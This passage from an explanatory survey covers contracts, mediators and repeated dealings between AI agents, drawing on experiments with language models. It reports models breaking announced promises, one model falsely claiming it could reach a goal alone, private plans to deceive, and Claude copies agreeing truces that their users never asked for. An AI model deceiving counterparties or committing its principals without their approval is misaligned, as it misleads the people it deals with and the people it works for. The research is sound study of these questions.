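| **Buyer's agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Buyer's agent cooperates by itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Buyer's agent defects by itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting and is better when the other agent delegates too. The incentive is weaker than under the contract, because an agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both agents to ignore the mediator and defect.

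In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other side did. The models had more trouble with the trust game, where the players have different roles, and every model succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 83%. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it and ignore the rest. The weaker models had more difficulty with mediators. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator even after a sound proposal had won.

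### Why both sides have to accept

The penalty contract binds both agents, but an agent might instead bind only itself by publishing an offer of payment that it can't withdraw. If each agent offers the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating, both will cooperate and the two payments will cancel out. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) found in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2005, that such offers don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players have full information and contracting is free, so agents may still need to negotiate.

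A player can also use an offer to commit itself to acting badly. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The best joint outcome is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives the first 1 and the second 2. But the first driver can make a binding promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. The first driver would then lose too much by swerving, so it will certainly go straight, and the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, while the joint payoff falls from 3 to 2.

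The same trick can end cooperation between the buyer and the supplier. Suppose defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5 instead of 3, and each agent has offered the other 1.6 for cooperating. Both then cooperate and get 2. The buyer's agent can do better by replacing its offer with two new ones. It promises to pay the supplier 3 if it cooperates, and 1.1 if it defects while the supplier's agent cooperates. The buyer's agent is then certain to defect, because cooperating would mean paying 3. The supplier's agent still chooses fast delivery, because 1.1 is slightly more than the 1 it would get from slow freight. The buyer ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4 and the supplier with 1.1.

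With the original payoff of 3, the buyer would get only 1.9 this way and would do better to leave its first offer in place. So whether one-sided offers work depends on the payoffs. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), who studied payments of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma, likewise cite earlier work showing that the efficient outcome cannot be reached in some versions of the game.

Later theorists solved the problem by requiring every party to accept the terms before any take effect. Geffner and colleagues show the benefit in a game where both players get 0 if they keep to their usual actions. If both switch, the first player gets 10 and the second loses 3. When offers bind without acceptance, the first player needs to offer only enough to stop the second from switching back, and the second ends up with less than 0. If either player can void all the offers, the second can reject any deal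 that leaves it below 0. The two can then agree that the first pays the second 6, which leaves the first with 4 and the second with 3.

Geffner and colleagues doubt that a player could usually cancel another's binding promise, so they also propose a method that doesn't require it. The players add to their promises in small steps and stop as soon as anyone objects. In the example, the first player raises its promised payment by 1 in each of six rounds. No single step is large enough to upset the original equilibrium, so both players can fall back on it if either tries to manipulate the process. Geffner and colleagues compare this to disarmament talks in which each side scraps a few weapons at a time. For software agents, the simpler method of letting one player cancel another's promise may be realistic, since a platform can hold a draft contract until both have signed it.

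Even so, the right to refuse a contract doesn't ensure that anyone will accept one. Rejecting every contract and then defecting is still an equilibrium, and agents can also fail to agree because each holds out for a larger share.

### Contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Tim Wyse and colleagues, tests whether language models can negotiate such agreements and benefit from them. It introduces CT-Bench, a game in which two players cross a four-by-four board from the same corner to the opposite one. The start and goal are green, and the other squares are half red and half blue. Entering a square uses up one chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores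 nothing.

Each player has only one of the two main colours, so it may need the other's help. In the main version of the game, players can promise to supply the chips for a certain number of each other's future moves, but they can't swap chips directly, and either can later refuse to keep its promise. A player that helps first is in the position of a supplier that ships goods before being paid.

Wyse and colleagues ran six models on 80 boards, with each model playing a copy of itself. On 20 boards, both players could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only the red player could reach the goal alone. The prompt told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

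Before playing, the models had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. In the programmatic version, they agreed on which squares each would supply chips for, and a separate model turned the conversation into a structured list. If both players accepted the list, code moved the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. In the natural-language version, the conversation was the contract, and the separate model reread it at every turn to judge whether it covered the proposed move.

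The table shows how often the models broke their promises without a contract, and how often both players reached the goal across all the boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Both finish without a contract | Both finish with a programmatic contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
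| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which did worst without contracts, gained the most from them. Broken promises can't fully explain these gains, because Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises and gained nothing. Contracts may also help by making the players plan their exchanges at the start. Wyse and colleagues tested a version of the game in which players swapped chips immediately, so there were no promises to break. Programmatic contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71% in this version, compared with 60% to 79% in the main one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making promises reliable, and some of it from planning.

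Contracts made the largest difference when one player was unreliable. In a separate test on the boards where each player needed the other, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 3.2. A programmatic contract raised these averages to 65.2 and 48.5. A firm could deal with an agent it has no reason to trust if the contract covers what matters.

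When GPT-4.1 played with Claude Haiku, which kept every promise it made, the contract lowered their combined score from at least 130 to about 120. Wyse and colleagues don't emphasise this result, but it suggests that agents that already keep their word can do worse when they fix the details in advance.

### Code against plain language

On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract. A programmatic contract raised that to 79%, while a natural-language contract lowered it to 46%.

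Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so the terms themselves don't explain the difference. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 under programmatic contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts. When a model declined a deal, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under a natural-language contract and 74% under a programmatic one. Models with natural-language contracts apparently assumed they had settled more in conversation than they had.

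Misjudged enforcement is a less likely cause, although the evidence is incomplete. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judging model had approved and found three errors, but that check doesn't show how often the model wrongly rejected a move that the contract covered.

### Who gained, and how they bargained

On the boards where only the blue player needed help, programmatic contracts raised its average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the red player's score. The contracts therefore protected the weaker player, but the stronger one had little reason to sign.

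Where the red player has a direct path in its own colour, it can score 70 alone, while the blue player scores nothing. Together they can score 140. Nash's rule would split the extra 70 equally, giving the red player 105 and the blue player 35. But about half the programmatic contracts on these boards had each player pay for the same number of squares, which produces a very different division. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to work out a contract and a new route together, and so fell back on balanced terms.

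The models bargained harder when they negotiated over points. In a third kind of contract, each player could promise the other up to 20 of its points for reaching the goal, a side payment like those Jackson and Wilkie studied. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red player began by demanding all 20 points. The blue player offered 5, and they settled on 18, with the red player promising no points to the blue player.

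Wyse and colleagues had another model classify the tactics. Take-it-or-leave-it offers worked well for the red player on the unequal boards, where that player gained on average 7.4 points more than it gave away. Deadline pressure brought a small gain when both players needed each other but usually backfired on the unequal boards. Claude Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. The Llama models seldom argued that the other side needed them more. These are correlations, so a tactic may look effective partly because agents used it when they already had a strong position.

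When copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position and chips, the red player on the unequal boards gained a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. An agent can use a strong outside option only if it knows how much the other side depends on the deal. The red player also opened every negotiation, and it got about 60% of the points even when neither side had a stronger position.

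Each CT-Bench game is a single encounter. This suits the claim that binding agreements work without a shared future, but it leaves out the long relationships in which reciprocity works best. A player could respond to a broken promise only later in the same game. The last-round problem appeared on boards where one player controlled the squares next to the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed the other, and it broke 30% of its promises to pay for those squares. A points contract, which could reward it when the other player finished, reduced this to 21%.

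### Gaps in contracts and the cost of writing them

The main objection to relying on contracts is that they are never complete. The buyer's and supplier's agents might provide for strikes and bank holidays but not for a new customs rule or a part that passes inspection and fails a month later. Even when they can foresee an event, it may be too unlikely to justify negotiating a clause. An incomplete contract also allows what economists call hold-up. If the supplier has bought machinery that is useful only to this buyer, the buyer's agent can use a gap in the contract to demand a lower price, because the supplier can no longer switch to another buyer without a loss.

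Writing a contract in code makes the problem worse in one respect, because the code carries out the written terms even if both parties later want something else. CT-Bench avoids this because its board never changes and both players see it before they negotiate. Wyse and colleagues accept that precise contracts may work less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome. Plain language leaves more room for interpretation, but in their experiment it also led the models to overlook gaps they could have filled with further deals.

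Language models could make contracts much cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets has costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do all of this at very low marginal cost. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because it uses computing power instead of a person's time. They expect this to make negotiation worthwhile even for small purchases.

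Contracts can have fewer gaps when clauses cost less to negotiate. Suppose a customs dispute has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cost the parties 50,000 without a clause to settle it. The clause is worth 50 on average, so the parties should leave it out if a lawyer charges 200 to negotiate it, but include it if two agents can agree on it for 1. Later changes also cost less to negotiate. When the customs rule arrives, the agents can negotiate an amendment that afternoon, provided the original contract sets out what happens if they fail to agree.

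Clauses that take little effort to draft can still be wrong. In one CT-Bench negotiation on a board where each player needed the other, a copy of GPT-4.1 offered a red chip for a blue square. The other copy corrected the mistake but then falsely claimed that it could reach the goal alone, and the first copy accepted the claim. The blue player ended up with the two red chips it had asked for and a green one.

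Shahidi and colleagues recognise a related limit on agents' instructions. A principal can't specify every case its agent might meet, and the agent may misinterpret the instructions it has. Making negotiation easier can also create problems. When applying for jobs takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose, and a flood of easily made offers and counter-offers could overwhelm a market in the same way. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether agents will make people better off overall. Their argument is strongest for clauses that parties could already have written but didn't think worth the expense. The parties still need some way to decide what to do about events that nobody foresaw and the contract doesn't cover.

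## The case for agreements that only future dealings enforce

Two agents that expect to keep trading can negotiate how to handle an unforeseen event when it happens. When the new customs rule arrives, the buyer's and supplier's agents can agree that each firm pays half the duty. If the buyer's agent later refuses to pay its half, the supplier's agent can stop delivering, and the buyer loses a trade worth more than the duty. The agents don't need a court or platform to enforce the agreement, or a contract clause that anticipated the rule.

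Agents could run their whole relationship on explicit terms that they keep only because they value future trade. Economists call this a relational contract. The difficulty is finding terms that each agent will still want to keep after the other has done its part.

### Prices that hold and prices that don't

Suppose a service is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, and the buyer pays a price *p* after each delivery. Any price between 4 and 10 is better for both than no trade. Once the seller has delivered, however, the buyer's agent could keep the money, and the seller would then never deliver again. Paying costs the buyer *p* now and preserves an expected δ/(1 − δ) further deliveries, each worth 10 − *p* to it. The buyer's agent therefore keeps paying as long as

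*p* ≤ (10 − *p*) × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to *p* ≤ 10δ.

At a δ of 0.8, the agreement holds at any price up to 8, including 7, which splits the gain of 6 equally. At a δ of 0.6, the highest price that holds is 6. The buyer's agent would not pay the first invoice at a price of 7, although both firms would have profited from an enforced agreement at that price. At a price of 6, the seller gains only 2 per delivery, but the buyer's agent does pay. Below a δ of 0.4, no price works, because the buyer's agent would not pay even what the service costs.

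The agents can negotiate a deposit as well as a price. At a δ of 0.6 and a price of 7, the buyer expects 1.5 further deliveries worth 3 each, so its agent will pay up to 4.5 after a delivery to keep the relationship going. If the buyer pays 2.5 in advance, it owes exactly 4.5 afterwards, and the agreement holds. The seller's agent has no reason to keep the deposit and deliver nothing, because delivering costs 4 and brings in the remaining 4.5 as well as the future trade. With a deposit of the right size, any price from 4 to 10 can hold if δ is at least 0.4.

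Smaller deliveries also help. If the risk of the relationship ending is constant over time, a 60% chance of surviving a week means about a 77.5% chance of surviving half a week. If the seller delivers half the service twice a week and invoices each time, the highest sustainable price for a full week's service rises from 6 to about 7.75. Two agents that never discussed terms might eventually find a deposit of 2.5 or half-weekly invoices by trial and error, but each failed attempt could end the relationship.

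### Why a longer future can delay agreement

At a δ of 0.8, every price from 4 to 8 will hold, so the agents still have to choose one. Suppose the buyer's agent insists on 6 and the seller's agent on 8, and the firms don't trade until one agent gives in. By holding out for another week, the seller's agent gives up the 2 it could have earned at a price of 6. If the buyer's agent gives in by the following week, the seller earns 2 more at each of an expected four further meetings, or 8 in total. Holding out is worthwhile if the buyer's agent has more than a 2/8, or 25%, chance of giving in. At a δ of 0.95, the seller expects 19 further meetings and 38 in extra earnings, so a chance of just over 5% is enough.

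The buyer's agent has the same stakes, gaining 4 a week at a price of 6 and 2 at a price of 8. This is the mechanism behind Fearon's claim that a longer future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. In the equilibrium where both are prepared to wait, each concedes just often enough to keep the other waiting, so the standoff lasts longer as δ rises. The delay uses up what the winner hoped to gain, so on average each side gets only what it could have had by conceding at once, which here is worth 2 a week. Together they get 4 a week out of a possible 6 and lose the other 2 to the delay.

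When the agents expect fewer future dealings, they have fewer prices to dispute. At a δ of 0.6, the seller's agent gains nothing by holding out for a price of 8, because the buyer's agent would not keep paying it.

Software doesn't remove this problem. Agents can exchange offers almost for free, but a standoff ends because weeks without deliveries lose the firms money, and using agents doesn't reduce that loss. The two firms could limit it by giving their agents a default price for deadlocks, as Geffner and colleagues suggest for negotiations generally. Without an enforcer, the default must also be a price that both sides have reason to honor. At a δ of 0.6, an equal split would end the deadlock, but the buyer's agent would then leave the first invoice unpaid.

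### Talking after a breach

Agents that can negotiate terms can also negotiate their way out of a punishment. Suppose they have agreed on a price of 7 at a δ of 0.8, with the understanding that a missed payment ends the relationship. If the buyer's agent misses a payment, ending the relationship would cost each firm an expected 12 in future trade. The buyer's agent proposes that they keep trading anyway, and both firms gain if the seller's agent accepts. But if the buyer's agent expects the seller's agent to accept from the start, it can miss a payment without losing anything, so the threat no longer deters it.

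In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another it can lead to. A threat to stop trading for good fails this test, since both would rather return to trading. A punishment passes if the injured party does better by carrying it out than by forgiving.

In the price example, the agents could agree that after a missed payment the seller resumes deliveries only once the buyer has paid a penalty of 9. The seller's agent has no reason to waive the penalty, because its firm would be giving up 9. The penalty also deters the breach, because a buyer's agent that withholds 7 has an 80% chance of meeting the seller again and paying 9, an expected cost of 7.2. If they do meet again, the buyer's agent will pay the penalty, because the restored relationship is worth 15 to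 its firm. Any penalty from 8.75 to 15 would work.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an offender can make amends without money. After a breach, it cooperates for a week while the injured party defects, so the offender gets 0 and the injured party gets 3. With the payoffs in the earlier table, this deters defection at the same δ of 1/2 as permanent retaliation, and the injured party prefers it to forgiving. Forgiver, the strategy that Claude Sonnet 4 followed in Pal and colleagues' experiment, is similar. But it returns to cooperating after a week in which both defected, so an opponent can refuse to make amends.

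Renegotiation seems to harm cooperation between people less than the theory predicts. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, ran a game in which players could punish cheating in one stage by how they played the next. Of the messages players sent, threats to punish cheating raised cooperation most, and promises to cooperate also helped. When players could talk again before the punishment stage, cooperation rose instead of collapsing. Players who had to choose from a short menu of messages that included threats did not make credible ones. Designers who restrict agents to a fixed set of message types might therefore lose some of the benefit of letting them talk.

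### When each side has its own records

So far, both agents have known what the other did, but in practice their records may differ. The buyer's bank may record a payment as sent on Friday while the supplier's system records it as arriving on Tuesday. The supplier's agent sees a late payment and doesn't know whether the buyer's agent is aware of it. If it retaliates without explaining why, it can set off the same cycle of retaliation that a mistake causes between tit-for-tat players, and neither agent can tell who started it.

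Two 1998 papers, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed how messages help in such cases. If the parties regularly announce what they have observed, they have a common record and can agree on when a punishment starts and ends. If the quality of their information meets certain conditions and δ is high enough, they can then sustain nearly all the outcomes that would be possible if everyone saw everything. The messages are still cheap talk, so the arrangement has to give each party a reason to report honestly.

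Paying the penalty to the seller discourages renegotiation, but if the seller receives 9 for every missed payment, its agent has a reason to falsely report payments as missing. The agents can remove that reason by making the seller's income independent of its own reports. However, if the penalty costs the buyer 9 and brings the seller nothing, both would gladly waive it in exchange for a smaller payment from the buyer to the seller. The problem is easier with three or more parties, because the penalty can go to one that neither made the report nor committed the breach.

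Compte also showed that the parties can gain by reporting less often. A single late payment is weak evidence of cheating, so agents that punish every one will often punish an honest buyer. If the seller's agent instead keeps its observations private for ten weeks and then reports them together, a single punishment can deter cheating over the whole period, so the agents carry out fewer mistaken punishments. The buyer's agent can't adjust its conduct in the meantime because it doesn't know how its record looks. The seller's agent loses this advantage if it comments on every invoice as it arrives.

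An experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) suggests that people use talk in much this way. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the recorded action matched the chosen one only 90% of the time. When both players saw the same record, a conversation before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points. Conversations before every round raised it further, mainly because players could propose cooperation again and return to agreements they had left incomplete. Players who could talk every round could ask what had happened before deciding whether to retaliate, and between 94% and 100% of them followed lenient, forgiving strategies. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) describe this experiment as the model for their own in *Playing Against the Machine*.

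### People negotiating with an AI

Anwar and Georgalos replaced one of the two people with GPT-5.2. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants at two British universities played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with an 80% chance of another round after every round and no errors in the record. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned 0. With these payoffs, cooperation can hold at any δ above 0.35, and the experiment's δ was 0.8.

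Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not exchange messages with it, 84% when they had one conversation before the first round, and 85% when they had a conversation before every round. GPT-5.2 did not cause the increase, because it cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games even without messages. About 40% of the participants who couldn't talk to it, and almost none of those who could, seemed to defect whatever it did. The prospect of many future rounds had made cooperation possible from the start, and the conversation led people to expect it.

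Further conversations added almost nothing here, unlike in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little left to discuss. The accurate record may be another reason, since the players had no mishaps to sort out.

Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the AI defected, they carried out their threats only about half the time. The theory of renegotiation predicts this, but the agreements survived because breaches were rare. Participants also seemed to guard less against the AI than against people. When they could talk before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which fitted 40% of participants. Against the AI, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat was absent. With so few defections, the estimates can't cleanly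 separate the two strategies. If the estimates are right, an agent less cooperative than GPT-5.2 could easily have exploited many of these participants.

### Do agents keep promises to one another?

The experiment with people is weak evidence about what happens when both sides are language models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with no later rounds. They told a model which action it had publicly announced and what the other two to four players had announced, then asked what it would do. For every possible combination of announcements, they took the most common of five answers.

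The models broke their promises in 56.6% of the scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, followed by GPT-5-mini at 66.7% and GPT-5 at 63.9%. The average combines very different kinds of broken promises, which Shi and colleagues grouped by who gained.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did so when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
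| The model gains at the group's expense | 38.4% |
| The group gains and the model doesn't | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

Many of the promises were not worth keeping. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, so a model that had announced it would stay at home could go without hurting anyone if everyone else stayed at home. In another game, models often caught fewer fish than they had announced because the lake would otherwise have collapsed. The 38.4% is therefore a better guide than the overall rate to how far one could trust these models. Even that figure may be too high for promises that a model made itself, because the experimenters assigned these promises and told the models to maximise their payout.

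Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that models gave for about 20,400 broken promises. Most models usually gave no sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. They may have chosen the best action without giving the promise any weight. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might have noticed and not mentioned it.

Qwen3-30B broke 29.4% of its promises, the lowest rate of any model tested. But a version of the same model broke nearly all its promises in Wyse and colleagues' board game when there was no contract. A firm therefore can't assume that a model's trustworthiness in one experiment will carry over to another.

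### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements and played the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made public announcements one after another, saw all the announcements, and chose their actions. Afterwards they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and each agent saw the ratings it had received before the next round.

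Three of the games show how much the results depended on the incentives. In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill, so anyone who orders an expensive dish pays only a fifth of its cost. In the public goods game, players can keep their tokens or put them in a common pot that grows by half before everyone shares it. In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by doing less than the others. The table gives the share of announcements the agents broke, then their average payoff, in groups made up of a single model.

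| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 3.00 | 97%, 2.00 | 27%, 2.00 | 98%, 2.99 |
| Public goods | 7.50 | 26%, 5.15 | 20%, 5.59 | 88%, 5.38 |
| Weakest link | 5.00 | 15%, 0.62 | 0%, 5.00 | 25%, 2.44 |

Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game and always reached the best outcome. In theory, cheap talk should help in such a game, because an agent that believes the others has no reason to break its word. GPT-5.2 broke few announcements in this game but earned very little, so honesty didn't guarantee good coordination.

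In the diner's dilemma, the rate of broken promises is a poor measure of cooperation. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned nearly the maximum payoff. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, but its payoff stayed at 2.00 because it kept ordering the expensive dish and had only started to announce it. When Shi and colleagues put Claude and GPT agents in the same group, trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 although every agent ordered the expensive dish in every round. The ratings evidently measured whether agents did what they announced, so a buyer's agent could earn a high rating by announcing that it won't pay and then not paying.

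Repetition helped more in the public goods game, at least for Claude. The Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and contributed nothing. By the tenth round they broke 8% and, judging by their payoffs, contributed about two of their five tokens on average. GPT agents became honest at a similar pace but had almost stopped contributing by the end.

In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans already included more than 90% of the breaches. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking separately for an intended action and an intended announcement. The private plans are also text that a model wrote on request, and they may not show how it reached its decision.

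These results are a weaker test of agreements that only future dealings enforce than one would expect from a ten-round game. The prompts told agents to maximise their outcome but did not say how likely another round was, so the agents had no δ to weigh against the temptation to break their word. In a group of five, an agent also can't punish one offender without hurting the other three. Both features may help explain why GPT-5.2 was such a bad partner here, even though it was a very good one in Anwar and Georgalos's two-player game, where it usually did what it had told people it would do.

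### Taking an announcement at its word

Agents can also lose because they interpret the same announcement differently. Suppose four agents announce that they will order cheap dishes. A fifth agent that takes this as a commitment orders a cheap dish too, while one that takes it as non-binding orders an expensive dish. The sceptical agent always does better in that round. If the other four keep their word, it gets 6.8 instead of 3. If all four break it, the sceptical agent gets 2, while a trusting agent gets −1.8 and raises the others' payoffs to 3.2 each. Trust can benefit an agent only through its effect on later rounds, and only if the other agents respond to it.

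Shi and colleagues use this to explain the results of putting one Llama agent in a group with four agents of another kind. When Llama announced first, it averaged 0.82 a round among GPT agents, while they averaged 2.37. Among Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and did not close. If an agent believes what it hears, hearing more before it acts adds to its losses. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing from everyone else, averaging 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

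The idea that Llama treats announcements as binding fits the GPT groups better than the Claude groups. The payoffs are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap dish in about a third of rounds among GPT agents and half of rounds among Claude agents, while the others always ordered expensive dishes. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they may well have misled Llama. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they had usually announced the expensive dish openly, and Llama ordered the cheap one anyway. The all-Llama groups also fit the idea of binding announcements poorly, since the copies of Llama announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish and only partly correct this when others take advantage.

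Llama's disadvantage also depended on the mix of agents. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. A firm would have to test its agent with the models it is likely to meet, and with as many of each.

An agent can decide whether to believe a promise by checking whether the sender would still gain by keeping it. At a δ of 0.8, a buyer's promise to pay 6 after delivery is credible, but a promise to pay 9 is not, however sincere it sounds. Many of the announcements in the diner's dilemma would have failed this check, because each agent gained 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish and the group had not agreed on any consequence.

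### Talk and steadier cooperation

Talk can raise cooperation between models even if nobody checks their promises. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), copies of four small open models played ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every action. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

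The steadier behaviour was mostly cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them. Rounds in which only one agent defected fell from 33% to 20%. Those rounds should have become more common if the agents had mainly used messages to lure each other into cooperating and then defecting themselves.

Part of the improvement came from messages stopping two models from switching actions every round. Without messages, most copies of Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B did this, even in a game where one action was always better. In the games where Lorè and colleagues checked, the two agents usually switched in step, which two tit-for-tat players would never do, so the switching was not reciprocity. The other two models, Falcon and Gemma, cooperated in about 70% of their moves without messages, and messages raised this by only about 10 percentage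 points.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing the latest message in recorded games with unrelated statements such as "The sky is blue". For Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. The unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points when they presented it as stray text, but increased it by 8.2 points when they presented it as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner said as well as to extra words. For Gemma and Granite, the partner's latest message had little immediate effect, so any benefit must have built up over earlier rounds.

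These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, making them much smaller than those a firm would probably trust with its contracts. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents kept choosing the same action, but didn't compare those actions with the promises in their messages. Their results support the idea that talk helps agents settle on one of several possible patterns, but don't show that an agent would keep a promise it could gain by breaking because it valued the relationship.

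### Truces that nobody ordered

Agents sometimes make agreements that their principals never asked for. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in August 2026, describes eight experiments with several copies of Claude in a shared environment. In one, three identical copies ran on separate machines and had contradictory tasks to carry out on the same server. The agents sometimes agreed on a truce.

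A truce of this kind has no outside enforcer, but it can keep agents from undoing one another's work indefinitely. The title of a commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), suggests that a truce may not help the users, however. If three users want the same server set up in three incompatible ways, a truce leaves at least two of them without what they asked for. They might still prefer it to an endless conflict, or they might prefer that their agent had stopped and told them about the problem.

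In the price example, the buyer's agent could tell whether an agreement was worth keeping because it knew what the service was worth to its firm. An agent that agrees to a truce has to guess whether its principal would prefer an unfinished task to a continued fight. If it guesses wrong, the principal can order it to resume the fight, and the other agents will learn that it could not commit its principal to the agreement.

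## How the two modes compare when games and models are held fixed

The experiments described so far used different games, prompts and models, and any of these differences could explain why one found more cooperation than another. CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, avoids most of this problem. It puts the same six models into the same four dilemmas and changes only the rules around them.

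The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and left out the games' usual names. One of the games is the buyer and supplier's prisoner's dilemma. The other three work as follows:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other until both reach 2.
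- In the trust game, an investor who has already put 1 into a business decides whether to add 4. The business quadruples the total, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share it equally. Each gets 10 if both cooperate, but the owner can keep all 20.
- The public goods game works as described earlier, with three players who can each contribute 1 unit. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

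Under repetition, the same players met again with a δ of 0.8 and could see their last three rounds. In both versions of reputation, each player met a randomly chosen partner every round. The simpler version showed the partner's recent rounds, while the fuller one also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and their partners before them. For contracts and mediators, the players made proposals, voted on them and played a single round under the winning proposal. Every match-up was run three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

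### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these rules can support cooperation between selfish players. If every player in a game strictly prefers some outcome to one of the game's equilibria, then with contracts or mediators the players can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They can also do so under repetition, or under reputation with full histories, if δ is high enough.

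In each case, the proof uses a version of grim trigger, with the worse equilibrium as the punishment. Under reputation, a player loses its good standing by defecting on partners in good standing, and the others cooperate only with players still in good standing. With contracts, everyone votes for terms that pay each cooperator more than anyone could gain by defecting, and the players go back to defecting if those terms don't win.

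A δ of 0.8 is high enough for permanent retaliation to work in all four games. The formula used earlier for grim trigger gives a threshold of 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the owner in the trust game.

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. Because the models saw only three rounds of history, Tewolde and colleagues can prove only a weaker result for repetition and reputation as they ran them. Cooperation is still an equilibrium in those two cases, but it may rest on threats that a player would rather not carry out. The stronger result holds for contracts and mediators.

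### The scores

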